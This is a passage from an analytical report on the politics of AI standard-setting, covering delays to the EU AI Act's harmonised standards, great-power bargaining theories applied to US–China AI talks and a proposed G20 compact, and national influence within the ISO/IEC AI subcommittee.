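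The regulation lists the missing standards as one reason for the postponement, along with delays in appointing national authorities and in preparing guidance and common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself if standards are not available. The Commission did not have them ready in time, so the standards bodies were not solely responsible for the postponement.

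### Why the standards were late

The Commission's explanation is that the subject was new and technically complex. Its timetable also made the work harder. The committee spent its first year working from a bill that legislators were still changing, and then had to match its drafts to the final text. The original deadline allowed about 23 months for ten sets of documents, although a single ISO standard can take 36 months.

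Europe also chose not to rely on some existing ISO and IEC work. The Commission's FAQ explains that ISO/IEC 42001 has different goals and definitions from the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The European Trade Union Confederation, which takes part in JTC 21, reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) that the committee had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC. Writing separate European texts probably added time, but it can't fully explain the delay, because the quality management standard was also a separate European text and was the first to be ready. The committee had approved that project by September 2024 and finished it in June 2026, an ordinary pace for an international standard.

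Capture is another possible explanation, since companies that dislike a rule benefit from delay, and providers of high-risk AI gained at least a year. But delay also hurts companies that want to know what compliance will involve, and the committee was not limited to industry. Trade unions took part, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes how the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

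The risk management draft is ambiguous evidence of capture. DIN's *AI Risk Management*, a project page from Germany's national standards body, explains that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk but that the draft specifies no acceptable levels. A critic could see this as letting companies judge themselves, but ISO 14971, the established standard on risk management for medical devices, takes the same approach because acceptable risk differs so much between products. The more important question is whether a regulator can reject a provider's criteria as too lax.

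Records of who objected to which clauses would help to distinguish capture from overload. Capture would be the better explanation if the same few companies had repeatedly blocked the clauses that would cost them most, whereas delays spread evenly across cheap and expensive clauses would suggest a shortage of time and expertise. JTC 21 admits a wide range of organisations, but people outside it can't make this comparison or check whose arguments prevailed. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined the Commission's oversight of the process and recorded the Commission's position that data protection and copyright prevented the committee's minutes from being released to the public.

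## Bargaining and power between states

The European Commission can set deadlines for CEN and CENELEC because the EU decides which products companies may sell in its market. Nobody has that authority over the United States, China and the EU together. A common rule needs the consent of all three, and each would usually prefer to keep its own rule.

Keohane's account of regimes focused on agreements that governments fail to reach because they lack information and find bargaining difficult. In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that this focus obscures the role of power. He thought that in global communications, states usually had several possible agreements that would benefit all of them, and they fought over which to adopt.

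An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Players in a prisoner's dilemma reach an inefficient outcome, so an inspector or a well-designed treaty can help both. When two states disagree over which of two efficient outcomes to choose, there is no such remedy, because any change that benefits one makes the other worse off. Krasner expected relative power to settle such disputes.

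### The value of walking away

Suppose two countries each have their own standard for the same product. Each gets 4 if both use its standard, 2 if both use the other's, and 0 if they fail to agree.

| | Country B uses standard A | Country B uses standard B |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A uses standard A** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Country A uses standard B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Both common standards are efficient, and both are equilibria, so whichever country commits first gets 4.

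Now suppose Country A's home market is so large that its firms prosper without foreign sales, and it gets 3 without an agreement. It would get 2 from standard B, so it refuses that standard. Country B still gets 0 without an agreement and 2 from standard A, so it accepts standard A. Standard A is now the only equilibrium, even though neither standard has become better or worse and Country A has made no threats.

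A coin toss no longer works either. It would give each country 3 on average, no more than Country A gets by staying out. If Country A lost the toss, it would get 2 by accepting the result and 3 by staying out.

If both countries get 3 without an agreement, neither will adopt the other's standard. A common standard is worth 6 in total, the same as two separate ones, so there is no gain to share if one country pays the other to switch.

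Krasner pointed out that a powerful state may also decide who takes part in the negotiations or who moves first. Weaker states can gain power too, by reducing the strong state's payoff if there is no agreement.

Compromise is harder over standards than over money. Urpelainen (2009), in *All or Nothing*, attributes this to what he calls increasing returns. Let *u*(π) be the value to a state of a share π of the gains from cooperation. Returns are increasing if λ*u*(π) > *u*(λπ) for any λ between 0 and 1, meaning the state would rather have a chance λ of the whole share than a fraction λ of it for certain. If *u*(π) = π², for example, an even split is worth ¼ to each state, while a coin toss for all the gains is worth ½ on average. States that can't trust each other to honour the result may settle for a blended standard that works worse than either original.

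Urpelainen's remedy is for governments to agree before national rules become entrenched. Governments in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, agreed to accept one another's test data on chemicals but failed to do the same for the notifications that companies file before making or selling a chemical. He concludes from documents and dozens of interviews that incompatible domestic rules were the main obstacle. Methods for testing frontier AI are still young, so by this reasoning they should be easier to harmonise now than after several legislatures have written different ones into law.

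### Krasner's four cases

Krasner found that regimes formed where strong states could not get what they wanted by acting alone. Cross-border radio broadcasting had no effective regime. Western governments transmitted programmes into the Soviet bloc, whose governments claimed a right to keep them out. The two sides disagreed on the principle, so the broadcasts continued and the Soviet Union jammed what it could.

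The same thing happened with remote sensing, the observation of the earth from satellites. Many countries wanted a right to consent before a foreign satellite photographed their territory. The United States, which launched its first Landsat satellite in 1972, could take the pictures without anyone's permission and rejected the claim.

Two radio transmitters on the same frequency can spoil each other's signals, so even a powerful state needs other states to cooperate in using the spectrum. Until the 1970s, governments treated spectrum allocation as simply a coordination problem and rarely quarreled over it. Developing countries then objected that first-come, first-served allocation would leave them nothing. With votes in the ITU and the ability to cause interference, they won some guaranteed satellite positions.

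International telephone calls also need a network at each end. Until the 1980s, national monopolies provided the calls jointly on agreed terms. New technology and deregulation then gave the United States attractive alternatives to this arrangement, and the rules moved towards competition, as the United States wanted.

These results fit the game well. Strong states acted alone where they could, and weak states gained something where they could spoil the outcome for everyone. But all four cases come from one industry, and Krasner acknowledged that states needed institutions to coordinate at all. A theory about choosing between standards also explains little about harm-limiting rules, which states are tempted to break.

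### Drezner's four outcomes

The political scientist Daniel Drezner extended the argument to regulation in general in his 2007 book *All Politics Is Global*. He measures power mainly by the size of the market a government regulates, which made the United States and the EU the great powers at the time. In the online magazine Cato Unbound (2007), he wrote that agreement between the great powers is necessary and sufficient for effective global governance of any transnational issue.

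In Drezner's theory, globalisation increases the reward for common rules but hardly reduces adjustment costs. In the game, these costs outweigh the reward for a country that already gets 3 at home. A common standard is worth 4 before adjustment, so it adds only 1, while switching to the other country's standard subtracts 2. The country will therefore not switch.

The outcome then depends on how much the great powers disagree with each other and with everyone else. The table shows the four combinations. The paperback edition, Drezner (2008), has a chapter each on finance and genetically modified crops.

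| | Other states' interests are close to a great power's | Other states' interests are far from the great powers' |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree** | Harmonised standards: internet protocols | Club standards: money laundering |
| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards: genetically modified crops | Sham standards: labour rights |

Harmonised standards are the easy case. Every country gains from using the same internet protocols, and few pay much to adopt them.

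Club standards arise when the great powers agree on rules that would hurt many other states, so they write the rules in a small body they control. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. In 2000 it named 15 jurisdictions as uncooperative, and most changed their laws rather than risk exclusion from major financial markets.

Rival standards arise when the great powers would lose too much by adopting each other's rules and each can find allies. This happened with genetically modified crops, which American farmers had planted widely but European consumers distrusted. The EU supported the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which lets countries refuse imports as a precaution. The United States stayed out of the protocol and won a case at the World Trade Organization in 2006 against European delays in approving the crops.

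Governments that disagree can still sign the same text if it sets a sham standard. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala describes such standards in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) as too loose and ambiguous to have any real effect. The International Labour Organization's conventions are a milder example. They contain definite rules but bind only the countries that ratify them, and the organisation relies almost entirely on reports and criticism to enforce them.

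### When the weak prevail

Drug patents are the most awkward case for Drezner. The United States and the EU had secured strict patent protection in the World Trade Organization (WTO). Countries with AIDS epidemics wanted to override drug patents to obtain cheaper medicines, and campaign groups supported them. In November 2001 all WTO members declared that the patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health.

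Drezner calls the case only "semi-deviant" because the United States' own interests may have shifted. It had just threatened to override a patent on an antibiotic it needed after the anthrax attacks that autumn. This is a reasonable defence, but by making it Drezner concedes that something other than market size and adjustment costs can change what a great power wants.

Private experts pose a different problem for Drezner's theory, since Büthe and Mattli found that organisation matters more than raw power inside ISO and IEC. Drezner answers that great powers delegate technical work when they care little about the details, and can take it back. A government overruling a committee once the stakes had risen would support this. He would be wrong if governments with large markets disliked a committee's standards and had the means to change them, but still accepted them.

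Drezner's theory can also become circular if observers infer adjustment costs from the outcome, calling them low when states agree and high when they don't. Ann Florini, in her reply for Cato Unbound (2007), observed that the explanation rests on adjustment costs alone and suggested climate policy as a test. The American government at the time clearly thought the costs were too high. The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States, and global emissions kept rising. This supports Drezner's theory, although the protocol also set no binding limits for China or India.

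Drezner tried to avoid circularity by predicting the costs from the type of industry. He expected them to be higher where the people affected, such as workers and consumers, cannot easily move elsewhere, and lower in finance, where capital is mobile. In his rejoinder in the same debate in Cato Unbound (2007), he accepted that costs are sometimes so high that not cooperating is best for everyone, which is the game's outcome when both countries get 3 at home. A fair test on AI would likewise estimate each power's costs before looking at what it signed.

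### What a common rule would cost each power

For the United States, the main drawback of a strict rule would be losing its lead in AI. After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the country would not put on the brakes and that he would "rather not integrate" while ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called China getting ahead the biggest American risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Limits on training, or inspections that opened American laboratories to foreigners, would therefore threaten the American lead, while an emergency telephone line would hardly affect it.

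The United States is behaving like the country that gets 3 without an agreement. How much it gains by staying out depends on the size of its lead. Trump put the lead at a year or more, but Mozilla estimated the lead over open-weight models at only about four months. If the lead is that short, the administration may be overestimating what it would give up by joining. Krasner's argument implies that American officials should become more willing to accept outside testing as the lead shrinks. Keohane's implies that they should want better information about Chinese models even while the lead is large.

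China would face different burdens. It has required security assessments for many public generative AI services since 2023, so domestic review before release would cause it little trouble. A limit on capabilities would be much worse for China if it froze the present American lead, and a ban on open-weight models would hurt many Chinese developers. China also wants freer access to chips. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule tightened chip restrictions on the day Trump and Xi met in November.

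The EU has few frontier developers, so a strict safety rule would burden its industry relatively little. The main difficulty in adjusting would be legal. The AI Act already places duties on general-purpose models, and a looser or different common rule would mean reopening legislation that took years to negotiate. The EU could therefore accept demanding rules more easily than either rival, but it has no frontier industry of comparable size to restrain in exchange and no seat in their bilateral talks.

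These estimates rely partly on what leaders say in public. Urpelainen notes that states misrepresent their resolve in order to get a better deal, so Trump's reluctance could be partly a bargaining position. However, tightening chip controls during a summit is a more credible signal than a remark to reporters.

### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments agreed in writing on two modest steps in September. Their teams had discussed AI shortly before the summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump had posted beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

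The American record is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's two commitments. The countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News reports that both governments announced the channel and that China's foreign ministry published its own short statement.

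Of the 2026 agreements, the channel is the closest to a harmonised standard in Drezner's scheme. Both governments benefit if one can quickly tell the other that a runaway system or a cyberattack was not deliberate, and neither has to restrain its companies. But the published commitments do not define an incident or require either side to report one, so a government could keep the channel open and never use it.

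Bessent wanted the dialogue to go further, and said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This too would commit neither side to much, since learning how a rival tests its models does not oblige anyone to adopt the method. It could be a first step towards a common test.

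Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not say that Trump agreed. The White House had not published its own account when the Polish broadcaster RMF24 published *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) that day.

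Trump described the result more warmly, speaking of "joint guardrails" at a press conference and telling Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulations for safety, but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes both remarks, neither of which specifies a rule. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thought the United States wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Such an agreement would fall at the American end of the range of efficient outcomes, much as Krasner would expect, but Global Times is state media and has its own reasons to describe American motives this way.

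### Human control of military decisions

After Shenzhen, Bessent alone announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He told CNBC about the agreement on 20 November, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that he did not expect it to affect competition between the countries.

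China's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions, and neither does the text the two leaders agreed with Vladimir Putin the same day. That text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons, but not AI. The leaders were evidently able to put security commitments in writing that day, although a text with Russia would also have needed Putin's consent.

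Bessent's wording also shifted from "any military decisions" to major military actions and operations. A rule for every decision would cover a drone that selects its own target, but one for major operations might require only that a general approve the start of a campaign. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

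An earlier promise was narrower but better documented. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House said this in a statement and that China's official summary echoed it. China had not taken this position before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

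Adjustment costs help explain the difference. Leaders gain little from letting software start a nuclear war, so the 2024 promise required little change from either side. Rules on autonomous weapons could require more. Frudd reports that in September the American Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. A strict rule on every military decision would interfere with such plans, but a rule limited to major operations might not.

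The 2026 agreement does not yet fit any of Drezner's four categories, because it has no published text to comply with. It would become a sham standard if both governments published Bessent's sentence without defining "involvement". It would be closer to a harmonised standard if they listed the decisions that require human approval and both already followed the list.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get a broader agreement through the G20, a group of large economies. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to put before leaders at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

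- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

This list is written down only as a British proposal. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

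Of the four items, almost any government could sign the first and last in general terms, which is how a sham standard would begin. Incident reporting probably has better prospects because the United States and China have already accepted a channel between governments, though Burnham's version would also put a duty on companies. Independent checks would probably be the hardest to agree on, since they could expose American laboratories to outsiders and might reveal how far behind Chinese ones are. If the final text let each developer choose its own examiner, the compact could keep independent checks in name with little burden on anyone.

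Britain has expertise to offer. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the annual budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British institute's. In Drezner's theory, though, expertise can't replace a great power's consent. The same article quotes Trump's claim in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

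Two precedents suggest that states will sign declarations on AI more readily than they will accept binding obligations. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* notes that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals, and that China did not attend the second day, which Britain reserved for countries with "shared values". *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reviewed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of rivalry in their treatment of AI. Turobov takes this as evidence that the group has protected cooperation on AI from other conflicts. Drezner's theory suggests a less hopeful reading, because the G20's AI principles are non-binding and require little of their signatories.

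If the United States or China refused, Britain could still go ahead with like-minded countries. Drezner accepts that such groups can cooperate, but without the great powers this one would not be a club in his sense. The most capable developers would also remain outside it unless they joined voluntarily.

### China's proposals

China has asked for a larger role in writing the rules since October 2023, when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative. In that document, China calls for risk-based testing and for AI to remain under human control. It also supports equal rights for all countries to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to cut off supplies. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai.

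The safety provisions are close to what Britain and many American companies say they want. The provisions on supplies are effectively an objection to American chip controls, so accepting the whole package would be a large concession for the United States. Both powers might prefer some common safety rules to none, but each attaches terms that improve its own position, which is the same difficulty Krasner saw in communications.

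China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). In Drezner's scheme, disagreement between great powers produces rival standards when each can attract allies, so these partnerships make rival standards more likely. They do not amount to a rival standard yet, because a country can accept Chinese training or equipment without adopting Chinese rules. The clearest sign of a rival standard would be partner governments requiring a Chinese safety test and not accepting American developers' own test results in its place.

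## How national institutions shape influence in ISO and IEC

China can also pursue its preferred rules inside the existing standards bodies. Each country's member casts one vote on a finished draft, regardless of market size, so China and the United States have the same vote as Luxembourg. Krasner and Drezner would still expect powerful states to get the rules they want, whereas Büthe and Mattli argue that influence depends mainly on how well a country organises its own experts.

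### From proposal to published standard

ISO's member in each country is the organisation "most broadly representative of standardization" there. In most rich countries this is a private body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). China's member, the Standardization Administration of China, is a government agency. Members often set up a "mirror committee" at home to follow an international committee's work and decide what their delegates should argue for.

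At the end of 2009, ISO had more than 3,000 committees, subcommittees and working groups, with about 50,000 participants. Most came from industry, and their employers paid for their time and travel. Büthe and Mattli describe standards development as an informal preliminary stage followed by five formal ones.

| Stage | What happens | What participants can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Experts explore a possible topic | Whether to have a standard at all |
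| Proposal | Members decide whether to start a project | Scope and basic approach |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Main technical choices |
| Committee | National delegations comment on successive drafts | Details of those choices |
| Enquiry | All national members comment and vote | Remaining technical details |
| Approval | Members vote on the final draft | Only whether to adopt it |

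A project does not return to an earlier stage unless members reject the draft outright. In April 2024, for example, the joint AI committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) passed resolutions registering a preliminary item on removing identifying details from training data and supporting an Indian expert as its editor. A company that joined then could help decide what counts as an identifying detail, while one that first heard of the project at the enquiry stage would be commenting on a definition others had written.

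Sustained opposition prevents consensus in ISO and IEC only if a member gives a technical reason for it. Committees have overruled objections that lacked one. This makes it harder for governments to intervene, because a ministry's dislike of a draft is not enough, though the ministry can still ask its engineers to look for a technical reason.

At ISO, a draft passes the enquiry vote if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If 49 countries vote, 13 can block a draft, so neither the United States nor China can block one alone.

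Delegates try to accommodate every national member's technical objections, but this helps a country only if it has a settled position. If two American experts give opposite advice, the committee cannot satisfy both and has little reason to treat either view as the American objection. A country's representatives therefore need to learn about projects early and present a single position.

### Institutional complementarity and its rivals

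Büthe and Mattli call their explanation institutional complementarity theory. Suppose two countries with domestic institutions D₁ and D₂ must agree on a standard through a single international institution, I₀. D₁ has greater complementarity with I₀ if it fits I₀ better than D₂ does, so that firms in the first country have an advantage in influencing what I₀ adopts.

European countries usually have one main national standards body, with a hierarchy much like ISO's. This body has good reason to share information about international projects and long experience in combining its members' views into one position. CEN and CENELEC can then help align the national positions before a project reaches ISO or IEC.

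The United States has several hundred standards organisations, including about 300 trade associations and 130 professional and scientific societies. Many earn part of their income by selling their own standards, compete with one another, and share news of international projects only with paying members. ANSI represents the country at ISO but has little authority over these organisations.

*Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) describes the resulting advantage as largely accidental, because these national systems developed long before international standards became so important. The advantage still lets European firms move first, which is valuable when each side prefers its own format.

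A theory based on state power would instead predict that international standards suited American and European firms about equally well, because the United States and Europe had markets of similar size.

The sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli proposed another explanation in 1999. They viewed standard-setting as scientific optimisation, in which engineers look for the best solution to a clearly defined problem. They argued that the engineers' expertise and shared professional status protect them from pressure by governments and employers. If so, a firm's nationality should not systematically affect its experience of ISO.

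Electrical plugs show a limit of this view. Nobody has found a plug design that fits more than a few countries' sockets and is at least as safe as current ones, so a world standard would require many countries to replace all their sockets. Engineers who agree completely on the physics can still disagree about which countries should have to do this.

### The 2001–02 survey

Büthe and Mattli tested these predictions by surveying standards managers and technical experts at firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. The firms made chemicals, rubber and plastic products, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. They received 1,385 responses, a response rate of 32 percent, which is about twice the usual rate for business surveys.

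| | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more standards to be international in future | 87% | 95% |
| Want standards developed first and foremost at international level | 52% | 93% |
| Usually hear of a relevant project at the preliminary stage | Under 7% | Over 11% |
| Usually know of it by the enquiry stage | Under 70% | 83% |
| Find that first proposals often or very often differ from their current practice | 21% | 9% |
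| Sometimes or often ask a government department for help | 9% | 14% |
| Sometimes or often ask their national standards body for help | 13% | 38% |

American and European firms expected the same future, but American firms were much less happy about it. One reason is that the initial proposals for international standards tended to differ more from American firms' existing practice. American firms should have had the advantage if ISO simply wrote down the practice of the largest market or the biggest multinationals. The gap was modest, however, as American firms averaged 2.42 and European firms 2.06 on a five-point scale of how often proposals differed from their practice.

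European firms also took part more. After Büthe and Mattli controlled for exports, switching costs, previous committee experience and other factors, a European firm was 11.5 percentage points less likely than a similar American one to be involved rarely or never. With these controls, firm size made no difference. When asked about the reasons for their successes, 73 percent of American firms and 79 percent of European firms rated early involvement as important or very important, far more than gave any other reason that rating.

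These results are hard to reconcile with Loya and Boli's view, because nationality clearly mattered. Mattli and Büthe also found few systematic differences in how firms rated the technical quality of American and European domestic standards, which weakens the reply Loya and Boli could make that European proposals were better.

### What the survey can establish

The survey recorded what managers believed and remembered. It is good evidence on when firms heard about projects, because managers are well placed to know this. It is weaker evidence on who influenced the final text, since a manager who likes ISO may overestimate the firm's success there. Comparing firms' written comments with successive drafts of a standard would measure influence more directly.

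Two-thirds of the people approached did not reply, and those who did were probably more interested in standards than the rest. This bias matters less for comparing the regions if it was similar in both.

The low figures for government help are weak evidence against state power. Firms may not ask for help because governments cannot provide it, or because officials already know what the firms want. The figures do show that firms did not usually try to influence a standard by lobbying a ministry.

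A bigger problem is that the United States and Europe differ in their voting power as well as their standards organisations. The EU's countries have 27 votes in ISO and the United States has one. European firms were already better informed at the preliminary stage, before any vote, which suggests that voting power is not the whole explanation. But delegates who expect European countries to vote together later may write European preferences into the first draft. The survey cannot fully separate the effect of standards organisations from that of voting power.

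Büthe and Mattli also studied financial reporting, where the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body, sets rules that companies follow in more than a hundred countries. In The Regulatory Review they report that American interests tend to prevail there because American institutions in finance spread information early and produce a single position, while European ones do not. State power alone cannot easily explain why the same two rivals get opposite results in the two fields. The comparison does not settle the question of votes, though, because the board's members do not vote as national delegations.

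### China's state-led system

China has both a huge market and a unified national system, so explanations based on state power and on institutional complementarity both predict that its influence will grow. If market power is decisive, China should be able to win even when it joins late, whereas if complementarity is decisive, it should do well where its experts join early and can defend their proposals on technical grounds.

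An early Chinese defeat supports the second prediction. In 2003, China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use WAPI, a Chinese method of securing Wi-Fi connections. It suspended the requirement in 2004 after American objections, and took WAPI to ISO and IEC. In 2006, the national members rejected WAPI and approved a competing method from the IEEE, an engineering association based in the United States. Manufacturers were already building the IEEE method into their products.

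China was united and had a large market, but it acted too late. Loya and Boli's account could also explain the result, because China kept WAPI's encryption method secret until shortly before the vote, leaving outside engineers little time to assess it.

*Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) includes among its cases New IP, a proposed redesign of the internet's architecture that Huawei and other Chinese organisations took to the ITU in 2019. The proposal did not win agreement, even though the ITU's members are governments, which might give a state-led system a better chance there than at ISO.

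China has had more success in winning senior posts. MacroPolo (2021) points out that Americans and Europeans ran nearly all the main standards organisations for much of the twentieth century, and that growing Chinese participation is eroding their dominance. Chinese executives were president of ISO from 2015 to 2017 and of IEC from 2020 to 2022. But a president has little say over individual texts. Committee chairs and secretariats have more because they help set agendas, and in 2010 OECD countries still held the great majority of those positions.

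Some American and European officials worry that China will use such posts to push through weak standards. Carnegie Endowment (2023), however, considers well-run organisations largely resistant to manipulation because their procedures are industry-led and consensus-based. WAPI's defeat supports this view. But consensus protects a committee only if enough of its members have the time and expertise to object.

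The number of Chinese proposals is a poor measure of influence, because a government that rewards firms for proposals will get more of them regardless of quality. Adopted standards are better evidence, especially if the final text keeps the proposal's main technical choices.

Ruhlig (2023), in testimony to a US congressional commission, described how China under Xi promotes domestic innovation and technological self-reliance out of concern about Western influence. In Krasner's theory, self-reliance would increase bargaining power because China could more easily do without an international agreement. But firms that build only to domestic standards have less reason to spend years in ISO committees, and complementarity theory implies that they would lose influence there.

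### Who leads the AI committee

SC 42 is a good place to test these theories on AI. The United States has held its two most senior posts from the start. Wael William Diab has been chair since the committee's creation and, according to ISO, will serve until the end of 2027. ANSI runs the secretariat. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 19 leadership posts as of September 2025, including those that partner committees fill in joint groups.

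| Country | Posts | Main roles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | Chair, committee manager, data |
| Ireland | 4 | Foundational standards, trustworthiness |
| Japan | 3 | Applications, health |
| United Kingdom | 2 | Testing |
| China | 1 | Computational approaches |
| Australia, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each | Joint groups with other committees |

National power explains this list poorly. Ireland has as many posts as the United States and four times as many as China. European countries together have nine of the 19, although Germany has none. China's role has also shrunk since the committee's early years. According to a list of past officers (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), Chinese experts once led a study group and served as secretary of the working group on applications, a post that Japan now fills.

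Project editors have less prestige than chairs but work more closely on the text. In October 2020, SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects. British, German and French experts edited eight of these, Indian, Japanese and Chinese experts edited one each, and the United States had no editors. The Chinese expert's project was a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. The European experts' projects included the standards on AI terminology and risk management, which later documents could build on.

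This pattern is close to what complementarity theory predicts, but it comes from a small sample that predates the boom in generative AI. Nationality can also be misleading. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that some large technology companies place experts on several countries' committees, so an Irish or British post may give an American company influence.

The American chair and secretariat fit the theory less well. One explanation is that American information technology experts work through a single coordinating committee, INCITS, and so avoid much of the fragmentation that Büthe and Mattli found in other industries. Their survey included no software or computer firms.

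### Who attends and who proposes

The committee's membership has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating countries and 16 observers. By September 2025, there were 49 participating countries and 26 observers, and about a third of the members came from developing countries. More than 800 experts worked on the committee's projects.

Far fewer countries attend the main meetings than belong to the committee. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) reports that more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts were expected at the April 2026 meeting in Singapore. That is about half of the 75 countries that belonged to the committee seven months earlier. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) lists the United States, Britain, China, Australia and New Zealand among those attending.

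At this meeting Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, the first international standard on how to test generative AI. It would cover benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Singapore has a small market and no leading developer of frontier models, so the proposal suggests that a well-organised country can set part of the agenda without much economic power. The evidence of Singapore's influence would be stronger if the finished standard kept its approach despite objections from larger countries.

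Organisations without a vote can also contribute. The committee accepted a project proposed by the OECD, and MLCommons reports that two standards in the same testing series now refer to its benchmarks. Complementarity theory focuses on national delegations, so it can leave out this route. The route may suit AI developers particularly well, because a consortium can write a benchmark quickly and then offer it to the committee.

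OpenAI and other advanced developers have largely stayed away from the committees. If Büthe and Mattli are right about early involvement, these developers will have less influence over the testing standard than older technology firms that attend regularly, even though the standard would apply to the developers' products.

Frontier AI is not yet central to the committee's programme. The 2025 plan includes new work on generative AI and on reporting incidents. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, appears only as a potential topic for five or more years ahead, on the list of the working group that China leads.

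Despite its advantage in ISO, Europe has not relied on ISO's texts for the AI Act, because influence over an international text is less useful to a government whose law requires something different. SC 42 and its European counterpart, JTC 21, still cooperate on some work, including a joint ballot on the functional safety of AI systems.

### Why rival countries' experts cooperate

SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, with an American chair. Its parent committee still included the United States, China and Russia in May 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026), although their governments have found it much harder to agree on AI.

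von Ingersleben-Seip explains the contrast through three variables: who belongs to the organisation, which issues it deals with, and what "game" its members play. In SC 42 the people at the table are mostly technical experts, and much of their work concerns terms, data quality and test methods. Their employers gain from a common answer, even if each would prefer its own. Officials negotiating over ethics or security have to defend national positions, and some may prefer no agreement to the other side's terms.

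The explanation is plausible, but its three variables usually change together. Experts tend to discuss technical issues and governments political ones, so it is hard to know which difference matters most. Von Ingersleben-Seip describes the supporting empirical analysis as preliminary.

Some evidence suggests that who takes part matters separately from the issue. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI and discuss international coordination. The subject was political, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes the meeting as taking place during a freeze in the two governments' relations on AI. However, scholars at such a meeting do not have to agree on a text. The governments have since opened their own dialogue, starting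 with an incident channel that requires little of either side, which suggests that the issue matters as well.

SC 42 also added societal concerns to its programme at the Beijing meeting, and it later produced an overview of ethical and societal issues. Experts from rival countries could therefore cooperate on a sensitive subject, although an overview can describe several positions without choosing between them. Agreeing on a standard that specified which capabilities a model must not have would be much harder, because the experts would need to settle a question on which their governments disagree.

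## When one market's rules spread abroad: the Brussels Effect

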